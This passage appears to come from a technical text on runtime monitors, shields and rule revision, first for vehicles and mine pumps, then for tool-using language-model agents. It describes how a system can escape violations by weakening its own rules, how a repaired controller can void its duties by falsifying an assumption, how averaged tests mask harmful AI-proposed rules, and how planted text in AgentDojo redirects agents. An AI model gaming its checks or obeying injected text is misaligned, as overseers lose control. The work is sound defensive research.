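How much such a monitor can find out depends on the system. In simulations of four benchmark systems, it ruled out between 40% and 83% of the configurations on average after 1,000 steps, even when it could observe every action. Which actions it observed mattered more than how many. For one system, two well-chosen actions were as informative as all eleven, while some sets of four ruled out nothing. In a fifth benchmark with 820 million configurations, Köhl and colleagues reduced the monitor to 65,536 states, so most configurations look identical from outside. If several configurations remain possible and their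 rules disagree, the safest verdict is again "unknown".

An FPGA, the configurable chip introduced earlier, can run a monitor without slowing the main computer, but designing a new circuit for each formula takes too long to do while the system is running. R2U2, a monitor with origins at NASA, avoids this by putting a fixed number of ready-made blocks for the temporal operators on the chip. A new formula only changes how data flow between these blocks. According to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers have integrated R2U2 into an aircraft.

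Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, criticise the fixed blocks for limiting which formulas fit. A chip with four "until" blocks can't run a formula that needs five, even if other blocks are idle. In their design, all the units are identical and can serve any operator. The monitor is meant for an ordinary chip, on the same silicon as the processor it watches. In simulation, a small version loaded a new formula in 41 clock cycles, which would take about 33 nanoseconds at the 1.25 GHz they calculate for a larger version. The larger version handles up to 16 predicates, 16 operators and time limits of 256 steps, or nearly 26 seconds at ten samples a second.

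This is far faster than any traffic rule requires, though it suits programs that need a check after every processor instruction. A car benefits more from the new formula being data, which engineers can send, sign and withdraw like any other file. But loading the formula quickly doesn't preserve open obligations. Hebballi and colleagues describe no step that converts the old formula's partial results for the new one, so an engineer who needs continuity would have to keep a second monitor running during the change.

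### Releasing the new version

A private car can usually wait until it is parked, when few obligations are open. A robotaxi fleet's central monitor, which might be counting unanswered requests from hundreds of cars, never reaches such a moment. Either way, a faulty monitor can make a whole fleet brake for nothing, so the release needs as much care as the edit. A cautious procedure has six steps:

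1. Give the rule a version number. Store the formula, thresholds and predicate code together with the reason for the change.
2. Run both versions on old recordings and on seeded violations.
3. Install the new monitor beside the old one, with only the old one able to trigger a response.
4. Compare their verdicts and explain every disagreement.
5. Switch a few cars first, at a moment when no obligation is open or after transferring the state.
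6. Keep the old monitor running in the background, and decide in advance what would make the fleet go back to it.

In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a similar process for any AI system that has a separate safety layer. Engineers correct the layer with small signed packages, without retraining the AI, and each package includes its test results. The system also records the version number with every decision, so an investigator who finds an alarm in the log can tell which version of the rule produced it.

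Malomgré and Simoens also show how to keep a correction from breaking what already worked. In one demonstration, a learned safety score wrongly approved 4,927 cells of a three-dimensional grid and correctly approved 783. Their program shrank or rejected any patch that would have affected the correct cells. After 12 rounds, all the wrong approvals were gone and all 783 correct ones remained. They describe this as a test of whether the process can run, not of safety in a real product. For a driving monitor, there is no complete grid to check patches against, only recordings.

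In step 4, engineers should write down which disagreements they expect before they look at the results:

| Change | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|
| Renamed event | None |
| Limit cut from 50 to 30 km/h | Only the new monitor raises an alarm, and only on that street between 30 and 50 km/h |
| Right turns on red banned | Only the new monitor raises an alarm, and only for right turns on red |
| Every second sample skipped | The new monitor's alarms come up to 0.1 s later |

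Any other disagreement points to a fault in one of the monitors, possibly the old one. Agreement needs the same scrutiny, because the trial may never have tested the rule. If no car ran a red light during the week's trial, neither monitor will have raised an alarm, and a new monitor that can't detect red lights would still have agreed with the old one. Engineers should therefore count the situations that tested the rule rather than the hours of driving.

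A small computer may also lack the computing power to run two monitors at once. The Raspberry Pi that checked 60 formulas on SENTIL's test drive could have checked about four more, too few for a second complete set. Engineers could instead compare a few rules at a time, or record the observations and run the new monitor on them overnight.

Returning to the old rule needs as much preparation as replacing it. Malomgré and Simoens include checks that stop an attacker from reinstalling an outdated version, and these could also block a legitimate return to the old rule. Engineers can avoid this by releasing the old rule again under a new version number. If they shut down the old monitor at the switch, going back requires another restart, which loses open obligations just as the first one did.

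## Revising a rule when its assumptions fail

The proof for the more permissive traffic-light shield from the section on responses assumes that amber always comes before red, so it guarantees nothing if that assumption fails. Suppose a car two cells from the line holds its speed of 2, and a faulty light then skips amber. The car is now at the line and will cross on red even if it brakes fully.

One remedy is to let the system revise its rules when its surroundings change. But a system that is free to rewrite its rules can remove any violation by weakening the rule. If a car keeps missing a 3-second deadline, extending the deadline to 10 seconds will stop the alarms without making the car safer.

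*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes the same dilemma in a hospital. A rule requires staff to respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a set time, and late responses become more common. The patients or staffing may have changed so that the old limit no longer fits, or care may have worsened. Reviewers can't tell which from the monitor's record alone.

### Monitoring the assumptions

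An assumption monitor is an ordinary runtime monitor whose formula describes the car's surroundings instead of the car. For the traffic light, the formula could be □(green → ○¬red), which is refuted if the light is observed to be green at one step and red at the next.

Some assumptions are rarely tested. If a fallback controller assumes the brakes can deliver 7 m/s², only hard braking can show that they no longer do, so a month of gentle driving on worn brakes produces no alarm. An alarm can also come too late to help. And a perception error can look like a faulty traffic light, so engineers should confirm that an assumption has failed before they change a rule.

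### Two duties and one pump

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, present RepairRL, a system that detects a failed assumption and repairs the specification automatically. It protects controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. It has two duties:

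□(high-water → ○pump-on)

□(methane → ○¬pump-on)

The shield depends on two assumptions. Two consecutive steps of pumping bring the water below the danger level, and high water and methane never occur together. The second assumption hides a conflict:

| High water | Methane | Required at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either |
| Yes | No | Pump on |
| No | Yes | Pump off |
| Yes | Yes | Pump on and pump off |

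No action satisfies the last row. The original shield never had to deal with it, because the assumption excluded it. RepairRL handles it as follows:

1. **Detection.** A checker compares each observation with the assumptions. When it finds high water and methane together, it pauses the learned controller's normal operation.
2. **Weaker assumptions.** A learning program looks for weaker assumptions that allow the observed trace. The simplest solution here is to delete the assumption that the two hazards never coincide.
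3. **Realizability check.** A synthesis program checks whether some strategy can still fulfil every duty, whatever the environment does within the new assumptions. Here the answer is no, and the program returns a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The environment only has to produce both hazards at once.
4. **Weaker duties.** The learning program uses the counter-strategy to weaken a duty, and repeats this until the specification is realizable.
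5. **New synthesis.** The synthesis program computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

The repaired high-water duty is

□((high-water ∧ ¬methane) → ○pump-on)

Weakening either the high-water duty or the methane duty would make the specification realizable. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the high-water duty and kept the methane duty unchanged because pumping near methane is highly dangerous, but the formulas contain no information about that danger.

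This repair does little harm if the alarm was false, because the old and new duties require exactly the same actions as long as the two hazards never coincide. Other repairs do more harm. The procedure only weakens a specification, so someone has to restore the original duties if conditions return to normal.

RepairRL uses GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic whose formulas describe starting conditions, rules for each step, and conditions that must hold again and again. The restriction makes synthesis much faster, since the time grows polynomially with the number of states. Synthesis for unrestricted formulas can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula.

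Georgescu and colleagues also tested a duty to clear high water eventually. This duty cannot be met if methane never leaves the mine, so they added the assumption that methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row. A finite trace cannot disprove an "infinitely often" assumption like this one, so the checker can only warn that methane has been present for a long time, and the warning does not start a repair.

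### Results for the mine pump and Seaquest

Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers in a simulated mine where the hazards never coincided, then tested them in one where the hazards could coincide. A run counted as successful if the controller fulfilled the repaired duties throughout. The reward combines the cost of electricity with penalties for switching and high water, so values closer to zero are better.

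| Controller | Successful in training | Successful in the test | Reward in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original duties | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired duties | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learned, original shield that steps aside in a conflict | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learned, RepairRL | 100% | 100% | −765 |

RepairRL was the only learned controller to succeed in the test, and it gave up much less to do so than the fixed controller with the repaired duties. However, its shield replaced 19% of the learned controller's actions, so the shield was doing a good part of the control.

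Engineers could also have resolved this conflict in advance by ranking the methane duty above the high-water duty, as in minimum-violation planning. The pump would then have stayed off whenever both hazards occurred. Automatic repair is more useful for conflicts that nobody foresaw.

The second test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The original shield relied on the assumption that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen. In the test, the rate doubled once 48 of the 64 units remained. A 23-step dive to the bottom would then leave 34 units, but the return would need 46. RepairRL therefore dropped the duty to rescue divers in two depth zones and kept the duty never to run out of oxygen.

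With RepairRL, the submarine never ran out of oxygen in the test. The two shields based on the old rate failed almost every time. RepairRL's average reward fell from 225 in training to 59 in the test. A shield built with the correct rates from the start scored 76, but each had only five training runs, so the difference could be due to chance. Two methods that penalise unsafe behaviour in training instead of blocking it also kept the oxygen above zero, but scored only 20 and 22.

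Whether a repair works also depends on when the assumption fails. If the rate had doubled with 40 units left, the old shield could already have let the submarine reach the bottom, where no repair could save it. Georgescu and colleagues state that the repaired shield can always continue from the current state, but the traffic light example shows that this needs a separate check. Without the amber assumption, a car that starts far enough back can still avoid crossing on red, but the car already at the line at speed 2 can't.

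The pause is also an obstacle outside a simulator. A game can stop while a program searches for a repair, but a moving car would meanwhile need a fallback controller that does not depend on the assumption that just failed. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated search and synthesis can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

### Giving up as little as possible

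The first repair that works may give up more than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) shows this with an arbiter, a chip component that gives two devices turns on a shared data line. One of its duties is to grant no access while the line is locked, and the engineers assumed that the line would never be locked. When a lock occurred, an earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the duty, so the new arbiter ignored locks. Assuming that every lock eventually ends would have been enough, and would have preserved all four of the arbiter's duties.

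Their method weakens formulas in three ways. It can narrow the situation in which a duty applies, allow an alternative outcome, or replace "now" with "eventually". It then compares the results by these criteria:

- If the assumptions are the same, the repair with the stronger duties is better.
- If the duties are the same, the repair with the stronger assumptions is better.
- If neither set of duties is stronger than the other, someone with knowledge of the system has to choose.

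The second criterion is unusual, because engineers normally prefer a system that works under weaker assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one surprising observation gives little evidence of what else might happen. A sweeping change to the assumptions may be wrong, and correcting it later could mean giving up a duty that a smaller change would have preserved. But a narrow assumption is more likely to fail again, and the system has no guarantee between each failure and the next repair.

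Georgescu and colleagues' method found a repair that ranked above deleting formulas in all five case studies. It examined more than 4,500 candidate specifications for the mine pump, and the researchers consider it too slow to use while a system runs. Engineers could use it to prepare repairs for failures they expect.

The mine-pump repair also shows how such a ranking can go wrong. In Georgescu and colleagues' full list of formulas, the repair leaves the high-water duty intact but weakens the methane duty. After methane appears, the pump may run at the next step if high water and methane are both present then, which is when pumping could cause an explosion. Yet Georgescu and colleagues report that the repair preserves all the original duties and that no one has to choose between them.

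The repaired specification also assumes that the two hazards never coincide *while the pump is running*. When both are present, the controller can violate this assumption by switching the pump on, and its remaining requirements then no longer apply. The repair is formally realizable because the controller can do this.

### Adjusting numbers inside a fixed proof

Some systems can adapt without weakening any duty. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove before release that a shield is safe for a range of conditions. While the system runs, measurements narrow that range, so the shield can become less cautious.

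One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. Full braking at a commanded rate B is therefore certain to slow the train by at least

b = θ_min B − φ_max

where θ_min is the lowest value that θ could have and φ_max is the highest value that φ could have. From speed v, the train can stop within v²/(2b).

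If the train travels at 30 m/s and B is 1 m/s², initial bounds of 0.8 for θ and 0.1 m/s² for φ give a b of 0.7 m/s² and a stopping distance of 643 metres. After some measurements, the bounds might improve to 0.95 and 0.05 m/s², which raises b to 0.9 m/s² and shortens the stopping distance to 500 metres, so the train can brake 143 metres later. Feng and colleagues require that better bounds never make a safe state count as unsafe, so the proof still applies after each update. Because the measurements contain noise, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

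The rule that the train must stop before the point never changes, so the system cannot escape a violation by relaxing it. But the method only helps with facts that engineers don't yet know, not with conditions that change in ways the model leaves out. In this example θ is constant, and the shield replaces a bound only with a tighter one. If the rails become wet halfway through the journey and braking gets weaker, the shield keeps the old bound, which is now wrong. Experts also have to write the model and the rules for updating the bounds, and prove both.

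### Letting an AI propose a new rule

Lanotte's scheme, from September 2026, lets an AI propose changes to the rule itself but not adopt them. A separate program called the governor, which doesn't learn, decides whether a proposal takes effect. The scheme covers rules of the form "after trigger A, response B follows within a time window, with at least a given probability".

Before release, the designer divides the trigger and the response into protected and adjustable parts:

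trigger = protected trigger ∨ adjustable trigger

response = protected response ∧ adjustable response

The "or" means that a protected trigger always activates the rule, whatever happens to the adjustable part. The "and" means that no response counts as a success without the protected part. The designer also fixes the permitted time windows and success thresholds. Revision then works as follows:

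1. A detector finds that the success rate has fallen, and the governor asks the AI for proposals.
2. The governor rejects any proposal that touches the protected parts or goes outside the permitted values, and selects at most one of the rest.
3. It monitors this candidate alongside the current rule, using only triggers that occur after the selection.
4. If the candidate passes a statistical test, it becomes the active rule from the next event on.

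Testing the candidate rule requires fresh data because the AI chose that rule for how well it fit the old data. If the AI tries eight rules and picks the one that performs best, part of that performance is probably luck.

The monitor checks each obligation against the version of the rule in force when the obligation arose. Suppose an alarm sounds when staff have 3 minutes to respond, and 2 minutes later the limit rises to 8 minutes. A response 6 minutes after the alarm is still late. A system therefore can't escape an approaching violation by extending the deadline. The monitor has to keep the old version until its last obligation closes, which could take a month for the 30-day notification rule. If the old rule was dangerous, a shield should apply the new one to the system's actions immediately, even though the monitor still checks open obligations against the old one.

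### The lifetime error bound

The governor can check the candidate after every new outcome, but frequent checks give a bad rule many chances to pass by luck. Lanotte therefore uses a cautious lower bound on the success rate. After q outcomes with an observed success rate p̂, it is

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / (2q)), where δ_q = 6δ/(π²q²)

Here δ is the error probability allowed for this test. The values δ_q add up to δ over all sample sizes, so the bound holds at every check simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

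Lanotte simulated candidates with a true success rate of 89.9%, just below the 90% threshold. An ordinary test, repeated after each outcome, accepted 190 of 1,000 candidates, while the cautious bound accepted none. When the true rate was 98%, the cautious bound needed a median of 1,461 outcomes to accept a candidate, compared with 54 for the repeated test.

The scheme also limits the probability of error over the system's life. With a total error budget of 5%, the first revision could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The probability that the governor ever activates a rule whose average success probability during its test was below the threshold is then at most 5%. This holds for any number of revisions, however unreliable the AI is, as long as each candidate is fixed before its test begins.

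The shrinking budget increases the amount of data needed only moderately. If half of each revision's budget goes to the protected triggers, passing a 90% threshold takes at least 928 protected outcomes with no failures for the first revision and about 1,270 for the tenth. Stricter thresholds need far more data, and at 99.9% the same formula requires about 19 million such outcomes. Lanotte allows for a sharper bound, which safety-critical rules would need.

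The bound covers only the outcomes collected during the test. To conclude that the rule will keep working, engineers must assume that the success rates stay stable after activation. Past data can't prove this, because two hospitals could have identical records today and one could halve its night staff tomorrow. The rate can also fall during the test itself, and a long good period at the start can then hide a bad one at the end.

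### When an average hides the dangerous cases

Suppose a hospital tests a new alarm rule with a 90% threshold. Only 5% of the alarms are critical, and these are the protected triggers.

| Alarms | Number | Answered in time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Critical | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

The total is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 20% = 94.1%, which is above the threshold even though staff answered only one critical alarm in five on time. If they had missed all 50, the total would still have been 93.1%. The governor's lower bound would need more than 1,000 alarms at the same rates to clear 90%. Protecting the rule's wording doesn't prevent this, because the rule still covers critical alarms and requires the right response.

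Lanotte's solution is to require the protected triggers to pass a separate test, which takes longer when those triggers are rare. Collecting 928 critical outcomes takes about 18,600 alarms if 5% of alarms are critical, and about 92,800 if 1% are.

Lanotte compared the two approaches on synthetic data, using a 90% threshold for both tests. The AI was a small model trained to predict overall success, and it never received the success rate for protected triggers. It therefore proposed harmful rules without intending to deceive the governor.

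| Synthetic test | Overall test only | Overall and protected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3% or 5% of triggers protected, all of which fail | Accepted in all 200 runs at each share | Never accepted |
| 7% protected, all of which fail | Accepted in 167 of 200 runs | Never accepted |
| 20% protected, 88% of which succeed | Accepted in all 100 runs | Never accepted |
| 20% protected, 92% of which succeed | Accepted in all 100 runs | Never accepted |
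| 20% protected, 95% of which succeed | Accepted in all 100 runs | Accepted in all 100 runs |

The fourth row shows a drawback of caution. That rule met both thresholds, but the evidence was still insufficient when the runs ended. The governor also tests only one candidate for each active rule, so a candidate that never passes can block all further revision.

In another experiment, the success rate for protected triggers fell in stages from 99% to 55% while the AI kept proposing revisions. With only the overall test, 27 of 100 simulated histories included a revision that took effect while the protected rate was below 90%, compared with none when both tests were used.

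Lanotte also simulated 30,000 hospital alarms to test a proposal to extend the response window from 3 to 8 time units. The overall success rate was 95.3%, but the rate for critical alarms was only 60.8%. The overall test accepted the proposal after 3,321 alarms, while the combined test never accepted it. Lanotte chose the underlying success rates in all these experiments, so the results show that masking can happen and that the combined test catches it, but not how common masking is in real hospitals or cars.

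The scheme also depends on what the designer chooses to protect. If the protected trigger leaves out a dangerous situation, the governor will not test that situation separately. If the protected response includes too much, it rules out useful revisions.

### Who should approve which change

Advocates of automatic repair can argue that a system may have to act before a person can revise the rule. When high water and methane coincide, the pump must be either on or off, even while the system waits for an engineer, and the original shield doesn't specify which. If the mine floods in ten minutes, an engineer who needs an hour to reply will be too late. RepairRL also logs which assumption failed and which duties it removed, so people can review the change afterwards.

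The case for human approval is that a rule's logical strength doesn't measure the harm done by breaking it. The two mine-pump duties have the same logical form, but breaking one floods the mine, while breaking the other may cause an explosion. The 2026 mine-pump repair shows that a program can rank a dangerous solution first and report it as an improvement. Some decisions are also outside the manufacturer's authority, since it can correct a formula that misstates a traffic law but only a legislator can change the law.

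These arguments apply to different kinds of change, so a reasonable division depends on what a change gives up:

| Change | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Better estimate within a proved range | Measurements show that the train brakes better than the initial bound | Automatic |
| Weaker assumption, same duties | The shield no longer relies on amber before red | Automatic, with review afterwards |
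| New value within permitted limits | The response window grows from 3 to 5 minutes | Automatic after tests on fresh data, with an engineer able to reverse it |
| Weaker duty that concerns only performance | The submarine stops rescuing divers in the deepest zones | Operator, who can approve it in advance |
| Weaker safety duty | The pump may run near methane | Safety engineers who are independent of the system's developers |
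| Different legal duty | Cars may pass a stopped school bus | Legislator or regulator |

The second row is safe to automate only if the current state allows the system to fulfil its duties under the weaker assumption. A program should also check that the controller can't make the new assumption false by its own actions, as the controller can in the mine-pump repair.

Engineers can agree on emergency responses beforehand. They could decide that the pump stays off whenever the two hazards coincide, and that miners leave if the water keeps rising. An automatic change that weakens a duty can also have an expiry time, so that the original duty returns unless someone approves the change.

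Approval is of little use if the person can't tell what the change does, and few people would spot the danger in the repaired methane formula by reading it. A program can instead search for short traces on which the old and new rules give different verdicts, and show them to the person. For the mine pump, one such trace has methane and high water at two consecutive steps, with the pump running at the second. The old rule forbids this trace and the new one allows it. A mine safety officer doesn't need to know temporal logic to judge whether it should be allowed.

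## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail server, a customer database or a payment system. The model proposes a call, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call. A monitor placed between the model and the tools can check each call before it runs.

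| Part of the method | Car | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Positions, speeds and signals | Tool calls, their results and the user's messages |
| Predicate | The car is within 2 metres of the stop line | The recipient is outside the company |
| Rule | Do not cross the line on red | Permissions, and calls that must come in a certain order |
| Response | Brake, or hand over to a fallback | Block the call, ask a person or end the run |

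Agents are easier to monitor than cars in two ways. Each tool call already has a name and arguments, so the monitor doesn't have to identify it from a camera image. Most calls can also wait. An email can usually be held for an hour until a manager approves it, but a car 21 metres from a red light has to brake immediately.

### A rule about customer files

Take the rule "send no customer file outside the company unless approval came first". For every file f and recipient r, it becomes

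□((send(f, r) ∧ customer(f) ∧ outside(r)) → ◆ approved(f, r))

where ◆ means "at some earlier step". The monitor stores each approval as a pair of file and recipient:

| Step | Event | Stored approvals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens clients.csv | None | No violation |
| 2 | The agent proposes to send it to a colleague | None | Allowed, since the colleague is inside the company |
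| 3 | A manager approves sending it to the auditor | (clients.csv, auditor) | No violation |
| 4 | The agent proposes to send it to the auditor | (clients.csv, auditor) | Allowed |
| 5 | The agent proposes to send it to a supplier | (clients.csv, auditor) | Violation, so the monitor blocks the call |

If the monitor stored only the file name, step 5 would pass. The approval should also identify the version of the file, in case the agent adds another 500 customers to it after step 3. The approval has to come from the manager's own message or the approval system, because an agent's statement that it has permission doesn't prove that it does.

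The number of files and recipients is unlimited, so this monitor needs a growing table instead of an automaton with a fixed number of states. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which has variables like f and r as well as time limits. In one of their examples, consent expires after 24 hours, so an export 12 hours after consent passes, but the same export at 48 hours is a violation.

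*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks rules with "eventually", such as "the agent eventually records why it opened the file", only after the run has ended. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that treats "done" as an ordinary call and blocks it while the task is incomplete, which gives an "eventually" rule a deadline.

### What counts as a customer file

The formula is precise except for the term "customer file". If that means any file in a folder called "Customers", it includes an empty template in that folder and leaves out a sales report elsewhere that names 200 customers. A language model could read and label each file, as one does in *MENTOR* for tasks and tool results in ordinary language. But if the model recognises 95% of customer files, the monitor will miss about one unapproved transfer in 20, even if its logic has been proved correct. It is safer for the database to attach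 the label when it exports the data.

Even classifying tools by name causes errors. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types such as "payment" and "deletion" by looking for keywords in their names. They also labelled 54 tools by hand, and the two methods agreed completely on 47. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate in their main test from 61.6% to 70.1%.

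That test used recorded runs of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails and other data to redirect the agent. Five general rules required approval before risky actions such as payments and deletions. They flagged 70.1% of the runs in which the attack succeeded, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The user in AgentDojo sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In another benchmark, where a simulated user keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of the recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

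A more specific rule worked better. It flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging all payments, this reduced flagged harmless runs from 11 to 6 out of 25, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The rule depends on trustworthy account data, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend counting a payee as known only if the agent's own lookup returned the name.

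### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language of the same name in which each rule has three parts. The customer-file rule would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to call the tool that sends files |
| Check | It is a customer file, the recipient is outside the company, and there is no earlier approval |
| Enforce | Ask the user |

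The response applies only if every condition in the check is true. The conditions are Python functions that can read the whole run so far, so they can check for an earlier approval. The other responses are to stop the run, to carry out a predefined action, and to have the language model re-examine its plan. The last is the weakest because it leaves the decision with the model that proposed the action.

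Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on three kinds of system. The first, an agent that writes and runs Python code, received 750 risky instructions. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The reported figure of over 90% appears to leave out two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for; without them, the share is 91%. On inspection, 58 of the 333 flagged programs were harmless.

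The second was a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. The rules reduced this to zero, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third was the Apollo driving system, which obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. This result adds little to the FixDrive results because the rules came from FixDrive.

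Wang and colleagues don't name the model that drove the code agent or the robot, which makes it hard to tell how far the results apply to other models. They used OpenAI's o1 to write rules, which stopped 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules covered only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples. Another, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned the robot from pouring anything, including water for a houseplant.

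Checking the conditions took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged 10 seconds. These times leave out the wait for a user's answer or for the model to re-examine its plan.

### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

An AgentSpec rule typically acts just before a forbidden step. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the risk earlier. One of their examples is a household agent that may spend at most 10 minutes outside the kitchen if it has left the stove on. The method has four steps:

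1. Describe each moment of past runs by a few yes-or-no predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. Count how often each state followed each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities. Add 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that a rare one doesn't get a probability of zero.
3. Compute the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from each state.
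4. During a new run, look up the current state and intervene if the risk is too high.

Suppose that when the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen, the next change is that it turns the stove off in 60% of cases and leaves in 40%. Once outside, it returns in time in 80% of cases and stays away too long in 20%. If the run is safe once the stove is off, the risks are

r(kitchen) = 0.4 × r(outside)

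r(outside) = 0.2 + 0.8 × r(kitchen)

which gives 12% in the kitchen and 29% outside. With a threshold of 20%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent leaves.

A state such as "light green, car stationary" doesn't include how long the car has been waiting, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown for traffic rules with time limits, much like the deadline counter in the section on generating monitors. Under one rule, a car must move off within 10 seconds of the light turning green if nobody with priority is ahead. Apollo updates its state every tenth of a second, so the countdown starts at 100. Each state then combines a traffic situation with the number of steps left, and the violation becomes one more state whose probability the monitor can compute. As they define it, the countdown allows one step too many. This hardly matters for a 10-second limit, but it extends a 0.2-second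 limit for an emergency stop to 0.3 seconds.

### ProbGuard's results and behavioural drift

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, another 2024 model. ProbGuard's threshold is a minimum probability of staying safe, so 0.9 is stricter than 0.3.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
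| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the model led to half as many unsafe runs as stopping at a threshold of 0.3, with nearly the same number of completed tasks. But the warning is only text added to the prompt, so the model can ignore it.

For vehicles, the researchers used Apollo, which is not a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a violation. They measured false alarms on separate safe runs.

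| Threshold | Warning before the violation | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 to 38.7 s | 100% |

At the threshold that gave the 38.7-second warning, the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe run, which makes that warning less impressive. At a threshold of 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, too late for a car that needs 1.5 seconds. Each check took about 100 milliseconds for the car and less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent with the probabilities computed in advance.

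ProbGuard learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them afterwards. Suppose a new language model makes the household agent return to the kitchen in 50% of cases instead of 80%. The true risk in the kitchen rises from 12% to 25%, which is above the threshold, but the monitor still reports 12% and gives no warning until the agent leaves. The researchers did not test such a change, and they list online updates as future work. Their statistical guarantee covers errors from having too few runs, not changes in behaviour. In the driving tests, the guarantee would need at least 185 runs, but they used 30 per scenario.

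Distribution shifts weaken a conformal bound in the same way. Engineers can compare recent transition counts with older ones and collect new runs whenever the model changes. They should also keep the plain 10-minute rule as a backstop, because it doesn't depend on probabilities.

### When agents gain tools, models or helpers

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, study agents that test websites for security flaws with the owner's permission. A contract states what the agent may do. In their example, it may test subdomains of example.com, read pages but not submit data, make at most 10,000 requests, and report only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor allows an action only if it passes five checks:

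- The target is in scope.
- The contract allows this type of action.
- The contract does not explicitly forbid it.
- Enough of the budget remains.
- Any declared data go only to permitted recipients.

If a page on example.com redirects the agent to another company's site, the monitor allows the first request but blocks the next one because its target is out of scope.

David and colleagues prove that the actions the monitor lets through always satisfy the contract, whatever the model proposes. An empty trace satisfies it, and each new action joins the trace only after passing all five checks against what came before. They checked the proof in Lean. Applying it to a real system requires assumptions that Lean can't check:

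| Proved | Assumed |
|---|---|
| Every trace that the monitor lets through satisfies the contract | Every action reaches the monitor before it takes effect |
| The checks give the right answer for each action as described | The software describes each action correctly |
| The contract still holds after any series of changes that keeps the monitoring in place | Each actual change does keep it in place |

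The last row covers agents that change during their work, and David and colleagues call this part of their theory "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee". What engineers have to preserve depends on the change. Replacing the language model doesn't affect the proof, which assumes nothing about the model, but it can make ProbGuard's probabilities wrong. A new tool must send all its actions through the monitor in a form the monitor can read. For example, software that sees only encrypted web traffic can't distinguish a request that reads a page from one that submits data, so the check has to happen before encryption.

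If the agent starts other agents, their actions must count towards the same limit. Otherwise, with a separate limit of 10,000 requests each, the agent and three helpers could make 40,000 requests in total.

Engineers can't rely on inspecting a new tool beforehand, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. This theory assumes a fixed contract. If an operator wants to change it, the approval and testing procedures from the previous section apply.

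### Formal monitors and model judges

Another option is to have a second language model judge each action. Its main advantage is coverage. An airline's policy may require that the customer confirmed a booking after seeing all the details, and customers can express this in countless ways. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, estimate that about two-thirds of the requirements in one airline benchmark concern procedures of this kind. Their judge reads the whole conversation before every call that would change a booking. They compared it with ToolGuard, which uses generated code to check only the call's arguments, and counted the tasks that an agent got right in all four attempts:

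| Agent | No check | Argument checks | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
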